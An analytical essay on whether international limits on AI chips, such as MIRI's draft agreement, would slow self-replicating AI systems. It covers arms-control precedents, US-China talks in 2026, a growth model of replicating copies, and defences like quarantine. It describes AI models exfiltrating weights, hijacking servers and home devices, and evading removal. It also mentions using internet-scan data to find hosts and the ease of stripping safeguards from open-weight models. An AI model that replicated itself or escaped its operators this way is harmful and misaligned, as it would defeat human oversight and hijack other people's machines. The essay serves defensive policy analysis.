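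A more immediate worry is that attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war far worse than the problem the attack was meant to solve. Scher and colleagues cite Iraq and Iran as military precedents, but neither had nuclear weapons. They also note that sanctions failed to stop North Korea from building them. The objection to an attack is especially strong for replication, because most of the copies would probably keep running.

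Countries that joined might lose power permanently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. A departing member would have to give twelve months' notice and, within that period, hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack afterwards if it tried to develop superintelligence. Taiwan or South Korea would lose one of its largest industries by leaving. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. He recommends an initial fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.

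### Two earlier treaties

Draft AI treaties often borrow from arms control agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Scher and colleagues model several articles on the same two treaties. The NPT is a useful comparison because nearly every state joined it. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may be a closer comparison in one respect, because it restricted products sold worldwide.

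| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Agreement on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main producers | Five recognised nuclear-weapon states | About two dozen makers of CFCs | Seven key states or territories, and a few dozen firms |
| Size of the market | No lawful market in nuclear weapons | Roughly $2 billion a year in CFC sales | About $1 trillion a year in spending on chips and data centres |
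| What members gained | Civil nuclear technology and some assurance about their neighbours | A protected ozone layer, with extra time and money for poorer countries | Access to supervised computing and less risk from AI |
| Parties | 191 | 198 | None yet |

The NPT became near-universal only gradually. It took effect in 1970, but China and France, two of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognised, joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues think a similar record would be disastrous for an agreement on superintelligence, since one failure anywhere could be fatal. An agreement meant only to slow replication could tolerate several outsiders, because each would add a limited number of hosts.

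The NPT also let the five recognised powers keep nuclear weapons while all other members renounced them, and some of those members still complain about this. The MIRI draft would be fairer in that respect because its training limits would also apply to the United States and China, which have the most to lose from them.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries a commercial reason to join. Members stopped buying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-damaging chemicals, from non-members and later stopped selling to them, so each new member left non-members with fewer possible customers. Developing countries got ten more years to phase out CFCs, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help them pay for alternatives. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. MIRI's plan is similar in that it would ban non-members' AI services and share the costs of monitoring.

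The protocol also let people keep their existing refrigerators. It cut production and let the old machines wear out, so nobody had to inspect homes. Letting old graphics cards wear out, as some supporters of chip limits might hope to do, would be riskier, because an old card can run an AI copy that sets up other copies, while an old refrigerator only leaks the gas it already contains.

Two advantages of the Montreal Protocol would be hard to reproduce in an agreement on AI chips. Companies soon had substitutes for most uses of CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell some of those substitutes. Nvidia has no comparable substitute for AI chips, unless inference-only chips turn out to be as profitable. Scientists could also measure the banned gases in the air. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, air samples from South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace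 much of the increase to eastern China. Researchers have no comparable way to measure how many AI copies are running worldwide.

### Governments in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He said the slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because he considered a Chinese lead in AI gravely dangerous.

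The Chinese government objected to that combination. A foreign ministry spokesman said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what safety cooperation could look like to Beijing while Washington denied China the best computing. An agreement limiting both countries' chips would be one answer, but Amodei wasn't proposing equal limits.

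China has its own reason to want controls on AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that certain nations and organisations could now use AI to find security weaknesses on a large scale and carry out complex attacks on Chinese infrastructure. However, his warning was mostly about American systems and foreign spies, and he did not mention limiting chips.

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, while Global Times feared that a slowdown would keep China behind. An agreement would have to persuade both governments that it would do neither, which is one reason supporters put so much emphasis on verification.

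Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed to hold talks on AI, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue, but both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither government's description mentions chip limits.

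On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks, but that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

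The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it doesn't restrict who can make or hold chips.

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as calling the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management. He credited AI with extraordinary prosperity and growth. His government would therefore probably refuse to join a chip agreement like MIRI's, which would leave the producers' coalition without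 the country that has the widest reach.

Xi is more favourable to international rules, but the cooperation he has proposed would spread AI rather than restrict it. In July he offered to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. *China's AI Strategy*, a 2025 essay by the Chinese scholar Di, goes further and recommends subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. The essay isn't government policy, but if China followed its advice, more countries would have models and cloud services worth protecting by the time they were asked to sign an agreement.

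American export policy shows how far the American and Chinese governments are from limiting chips together. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule on data centres abroad. Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. By then the chips might matter less for training the best model, but they would still run copies of an AI very well. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders are expected to meet again in December.

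The producers would give up a great deal of money. Nvidia took in about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, mostly from data centres. World sales of DRAM came to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint, and two South Korean companies and one American company received most of it. Much of that memory goes into phones and ordinary computers, so only part of the revenue would be at risk. Still, a limit on AI chips would hit the most profitable part of the business during a shortage. Governments in Seoul, Taipei and The Hague would have to explain the loss to workers and shareholders, many of whom doubt the danger.

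Supporters of the agreement think even this burden is small compared with the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. They concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist and suggest building up to it in stages. In its summary of the draft, MIRI proposes that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking the AI hardware in their own countries. They would then set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. Limits on training would follow, and then other countries would join.

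The incident channel agreed in September fits the second of these stages, although the two countries have not announced the promise MIRI would put first. The channel could help against replication long before any limit on chips. If Chinese officials found copies on servers in the United States, they could send the addresses to their American counterparts, who could order the owners to shut them down. The same would work in reverse. For a copy in Brazil or Malaysia, both governments would still need help from local authorities.

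## How much the restrictions would slow replication

If enough states joined and the agreement put most high-end chips out of a replicating system's reach, how much its spread slowed would depend on what had limited it before. A system that spent most of its time looking for machines would slow down at once, but one that spent most of its time installing software might not slow down until it ran out of machines.

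### A growth model

A simple model needs three quantities. Each running copy sets up new copies at a rate of b per day, owners and defenders remove a share d of the copies each day, and the total can't exceed the number of available hosts. While there are still plenty of hosts:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (b − d)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. If d is larger than b, the population shrinks. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports the same condition from Anthropic's researchers, who said that a network of hijacked devices could keep growing if each infected enough others. Three of the four skills that UK AISI's RepliBench tests (obtaining resources, getting weights out and installing them) raise b, and the fourth, staying on a machine, lowers d.

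Nobody has measured b or d for an AI system loose on the internet, so these numbers are illustrative. If b is 0.30 a day, each copy produces a new one every 3.3 days on average. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, so if they removed each copy as soon as they found it, d would be about 0.07 a day (0.693 ÷ 10). The population would then grow at a rate of 0.23 a day, doubling every three days. Starting from one copy, it would pass a million in about 60 days.

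### If hosts are easy to find

In the first case, every copy can find a free host without delay, so b stays at 0.30 until the hosts run out. With a million hosts, the population reaches its limit after 60 days.

If an agreement removes 90 per cent of the hosts, the population reaches its new limit of 100,000 after 50 days. Until then it is as large as it would have been without the agreement. The restriction prevents only the last 3.3 doublings (2^3.3 is about 10), or ten days of growth. Removing 99 per cent of the hosts would prevent 6.6 doublings, or 20 days of growth.

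A worldwide treaty would gain little time for a government that needs to react, but it would keep the final number of copies ten times smaller for as long as the restriction lasts. The copies could then do about a tenth as much work, and defenders would have a tenth as many machines to clean. Whether this counts as slowing replication depends on whether the harm comes from how soon the copies appear or from how many there eventually are.

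### If copies have to search

In the second case, copies try machines at random, and most attempts fail because the machine is unsuitable. Removing half of the usable hosts then doubles the time a copy takes to find one, so b is proportional to the share of usable hosts that remains.

| Usable hosts left | b | b − d | Result | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.23 | Doubles every 3.0 days | 30 days |
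| 50% | 0.15 | 0.08 | Doubles every 8.7 days | 86 days |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.02 | Doubles every 35 days | 345 days |
| 20% | 0.06 | −0.01 | Halves every 69 days | Never |
| 10% | 0.03 | −0.04 | Halves every 17 days | Never |

The population stops growing when the share of hosts left falls to d ÷ b, which is 23 per cent here. An agreement could therefore end the spread without reaching every host. An epidemic likewise dies out once each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

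Free hosts also get harder to find as copies occupy them. If a machine can be infected again after a clean-up, the population levels off when so few hosts are free that new copies only replace the ones defenders remove. This happens at about 767,000 copies with a million hosts and about 267,000 with half a million, so halving the hosts cuts the final number by almost two-thirds.

A single copy can also fail by chance before it spreads. In this model, the chance that its line dies out is d ÷ b, which is 23 per cent with all the hosts and 47 per cent with half of them. An outbreak starting with ten copies would almost certainly survive in either case.

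### Which case is more realistic

The time a copy takes to produce another is roughly its search time plus its set-up time, and chip restrictions lengthen only the search for a host. If the search takes 2 hours and set-up takes 50, halving the number of hosts doubles the search time but raises the total only from 52 hours to 54. If the search takes 50 hours and set-up takes 2, the same restriction raises the total from 52 hours to 102.

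*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* identifies finding suitable servers as the likely main bottleneck for models that run on data-centre chips. These models therefore probably belong in the second case, and fewer such servers would slow their replication.

But the system could search selectively instead of at random. Services such as Censys scan the whole internet and record what software each machine appears to run. Security researchers use this data to study infected devices, and a replicating system could use it to list promising servers. A good list would bring the system closer to the first case, in which restrictions do little to slow replication until the hosts run out.

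Cheap home devices are already close to the first case. They are plentiful and easy to break into, but so slow that setting up a model takes days. Ordinary criminals find them easily. KrebsOnSecurity's *DDoS Botnet Aisuru Blankets US ISPs in Record DDoS* (2025) describes Aisuru, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that grew to an estimated 300,000 routers, cameras and similar devices in a little over a year. Its operators continuously scan the internet for devices with old software or factory passwords.

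### Two published estimates

Palisade has published a simulator that chains together its measured success rates and replication times. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the version based on Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That is 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes, which would make b about 19 a day in the growth model.

At that speed, hardly any restriction would be strict enough. Removing 90 per cent of the hosts in the first case would prevent less than three hours of growth. In the second case, the population would still double every nine hours, and it would shrink only if more than 99.6 per cent of the hosts were removed.

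But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, so it can't show what would happen if hosts were scarce. The agents in the underlying experiments also knew which machine to attack, so the search time was close to zero. Palisade calls the result an upper limit. It shows how fast copying could be if the search were easy, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how much an agreement would slow copying by making the search harder.

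Anthropic's researchers expect much slower growth on home devices, with "a doubling time of days", NDTV reports. If every copy did nothing but set up the next one and never failed, the population would double once per set-up. Based on the researchers' set-up times, that would be every 1.2 to 2.1 days for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and every 3.0 to 6.3 days for Gemma. If defenders removed copies at the illustrative rate of 0.07 a day, the range across both models would be 1.3 to 17 days, which includes the three-day doubling time used above.

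These are still best cases for the replicator, because neither model completed the whole process alone in Anthropic's tests. Tom's Hardware points out that an ordinary worm, a program that copies itself between computers, can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. A worm would reach the same devices before an AI system did, though the AI system might later get into machines that the worm's fixed instructions couldn't handle.

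The value of b would not have to stay constant either. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports an Anthropic experiment in which the Qwen model left notes for its successors about what had worked. The success rate for set-up rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. The notes could improve from copy to copy even though the weights remained identical. If b rises in proportion to the success rate, an increase to 84 per cent would nearly cancel the loss of half the hosts.

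### Large models, small models and agents without weights

Chip restrictions would slow the replication of large models the most. GLM-5.2 needs five to ten linked data-centre chips, so it has to search for one of the few possible hosts. An expert quoted by Live Science doubts that a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos could feasibly replicate at present, because it needs so many resources. An agreement would reduce the number of suitable clusters and put many of the others in professionally guarded buildings, where d would also be higher. All this assumes a limit well below the one in MIRI's draft.

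A 27-billion-parameter model would lose less, because it could probably fall back on gaming cards.

The restrictions would leave b, d and the number of hosts almost unchanged for small models on home devices, since no proposal for limiting high-end chips covers TV boxes. However, the hosts would remain so weak that a network the size of Aisuru would do the work of about six H100s.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, doubts that such a network would copy whole models from device to device. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says it would more likely install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Only a few machines would then need to run the model. Chip restrictions might matter somewhat more in that case, because those machines would work far better with good chips,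 and defenders who found those machines could disable the rest.

Agents that use a company's model don't need chips of their own. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains that agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw consist of text files of about 50 kilobytes. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is 270,000 times larger. An agent made of such small files could copy itself to almost any computer in under a second. Its removal would depend on when the company cancelled its keys, so the removal rate d could be zero for weeks and then enormous for one afternoon, which a constant rate describes poorly.

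| Replicating system | Main limit on its spread | Effect of chip restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Large open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 | Finding several linked data-centre chips | Large, if the rules cover small clusters |
| 27-billion-parameter model | Finding a reachable machine with a good GPU | Moderate, because gaming cards remain |
| Small model on home devices | Its own ability and days of set-up | Very small |
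| Agent using a company's model | Accounts and keys | Very small, except through higher prices |

### Delaying more capable systems

The restrictions could also slow replication indirectly, by delaying the training of models that are better at it. A more capable model would find hosts faster, fail less often during set-up and be harder to remove, so b would rise and d would fall. Preventing such a model from being trained could slow replication more than removing half the hosts of a weaker one.

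How much the restrictions would slow replication depends on timing, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. Barnett rates the ways governments could lose control of AI by how reversible they are. He considers losing track of existing chips, through smuggling or otherwise, difficult to reverse, and the release of autonomous models almost impossible to reverse. By these he means self-replicating models that can also adapt when people try to shut them down.

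He adds that some of these systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. For a dangerous one, he cites a report from the research organisation RAND that considers extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even those might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

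Keeping the weights private leaves more options, but they are limited. Barnett notes that training normally leaves many copies of a model on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and that nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading if the developer has shared them with only a few partners.

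GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B are already public and would remain so permanently, even if an agreement were signed tomorrow. The same would be true of any better open-weight model released before the signing. The indirect effect is therefore most valuable if the agreement comes early.

The public models might become less dangerous with time. A frozen model was trained on information about older security weaknesses, which software companies keep fixing. It can still look for new ones, but b should fall if defenders improve while the model stays the same. This works only if nobody can cheaply improve the model, but MIRI's draft would allow small improvements.

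### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two consequences. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level, because the training costs less. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Better chips and better algorithms cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

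Together, these effects normally keep the largest developers ahead. They reach a new ability first and have something better by the time individuals can reproduce it. Pilz and colleagues think the largest developers could use that lead for defence, for example by offering security tools that detect attacks from weaker models. They caution that some abilities may favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model.

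A ban on large training runs could reduce this advantage. Pilz and colleagues also consider a case where extra computing no longer makes the leaders' models more useful. There, the leaders stop pulling ahead but the access effect continues, so everyone else gradually catches up. Under MIRI's draft, defenders could keep using today's best models but couldn't train much better ones, while small developers could continue to improve theirs unless the draft's limits on AI research stopped them. The gap between defenders and freely available replicators would narrow, although both would be weaker than in a world without limits.

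How quickly this would happen is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that training a model able to replicate itself now takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the amount needed to train a 27-billion-parameter model on 37 trillion tokens of text. The table shows when the computing needed for the same ability would fall below the draft's two thresholds if research continued at a constant pace. The middle row uses an assumed rate between the two estimates.

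| Yearly fall in training computing | Below the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP | Below monitoring at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 10-fold | 9 months | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 19 months |

These estimates are about training. Which machines can serve as hosts depends on how small a finished model can be and still replicate. Anthropic forecasts that 30-billion-parameter models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which would be a 25-fold reduction in size about six months after GLM-5.2's release. Chris Canal, who runs the AI-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027, about a year after that release.

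Controlling data-centre chips alone could hold back a replicator with GLM-5.2's ability for roughly those six to twelve months. Nearly all the machines that can host GLM-5.2 contain data-centre chips. If a 30-billion-parameter model could do the same job, its possible hosts would include about 31 million H100-equivalents of AI chips and, by the rough counts in an earlier section, some 13 million gaming cards and Macs. Perfect control over every AI chip would still leave about 30 per cent of these hosts. In the search case, growth stops at 23 per cent, so the population would still double every 35 days.

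Training limits and host limits therefore reinforce each other. If training limits and research rules slow progress in making capable models smaller, an agreement on data-centre chips remains useful for longer. Otherwise, negotiators have to keep lowering the threshold for restricted chips until it covers home computers.

### Other ways to slow copying

Some defences raise d or lower b without restricting chips, and there is good evidence for one of them, quarantining infected customers. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied 220 customers of a European internet provider whose devices had caught Mirai. The provider quarantined some of them by blocking all but 41 approved websites and showing them how to remove the infection. Anthropic's researchers took their figure of 92 per cent of infections cleared within 14 days from this study.

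Many infections also disappeared without any notice to the customer. Three results put that share at between 58 and 74 per cent, and Anthropic's post compares the highest of them with the 92 per cent under quarantine. Emails alone made no measurable difference. If removal happens at a constant rate and all these figures cover 14 days, the removal rate d is about 0.18 a day with quarantine and 0.06 to 0.10 without notice.

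A replicating AI might not disappear as easily as Mirai. Mirai doesn't survive a restart, which Çetin and colleagues think is probably why the removal rate was high even when customers weren't notified. An AI copy has to store gigabytes of weights on the device or download them again, and it could set itself to start automatically. Fewer copies would then disappear on their own, which would make quarantine more valuable but leave the customer with more work.

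Finding the infected homes is another problem. On a typical day, the researchers' sensors picked up about 150 infected addresses on the provider's network, but the outside reports the provider relied on covered only about a tenth as many. If quarantine reached one infected customer in ten, the average removal rate would rise only from about 0.08 to 0.09. Mirai was easy to recognise because it scanned the internet conspicuously and left a distinctive mark in its traffic. An AI system that worked from a list of targets could be less conspicuous, though transfers of its weights might reveal it.

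Internet providers have little reason to pay for quarantining infected customers, whose devices mostly harm other people. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* similarly concludes that quarantine works but is costly. A government could require it by law, which would cost far less than restricting the chip industry. Quarantine suits homes, where about 88 per cent of Mirai-infected addresses were, but would do little for servers in data centres.

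Secure defaults reduce the number of usable hosts. Britain now bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Volný reports that some cheap Android boxes ship with an open debugging port that lets anyone on the network control them, whereas standard Android keeps the port closed until the owner opens it. A rule against open ports would make new boxes harder to hijack, but it wouldn't fix the millions already in people's homes. Bailey told Engadget that even misbehaving agents would struggle against hardened devices, and that the right response looks much like ordinary computer security.

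The next table shows how these measures would affect the same illustrative population, assuming that copies have to search and that each measure reaches every host, which no real measure would.

| Measure | b | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.07 | Doubles every 3.0 days |
| Quarantine | 0.30 | 0.18 | Doubles every 5.8 days |
| Half the hosts removed | 0.15 | 0.07 | Doubles every 8.7 days |
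| Quarantine and half the hosts removed | 0.15 | 0.18 | Halves every 23 days |
| Defenders remove half the copies within two days | 0.30 | 0.35 | Halves in about two weeks |

Quarantine and removing half the hosts each slow the growth, but only the two together reverse it. With quarantine, the population starts to shrink once 40 per cent of the hosts are gone, compared with 77 per cent without it. The measures combine in this way only if they affect the same machines. A memory limit on new gaming cards would combine with a quarantine for home routers, because gaming computers are in homes and connect through internet providers, but a register of data-centre chips would not.

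The scenario in the last row requires no hardware restrictions. If defenders can remove half the copies in less time than the population would otherwise take to double, which is 2.3 days here, the population shrinks however many hosts there are. Cutting the time to remove half the copies from ten days to two would be hard for most companies, but it would also help against human attackers.

Protecting weights acts earlier, by keeping a private model on its developer's servers. According to *Personality self-replicators*, some companies have begun to add safeguards against this kind of escape. These safeguards don't help with open-weight models, and training such a model to refuse to replicate isn't a substitute. Canal says nobody has a robust safeguard for open-weight models. His company, working with the safety organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards can be removed with basically any method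 that a web search turns up.

Unlike these defences, chip restrictions can limit how much computing power the copies could ever use, and they work even if nobody has noticed the copies. Quarantine can begin only after someone detects an infection, and neither quarantine nor better passwords would stop a person who deliberately runs a replicator on his own hardware. A limit on high-end chips wouldn't stop him from using a gaming computer, but it would keep him from starting with a thousand H100s.
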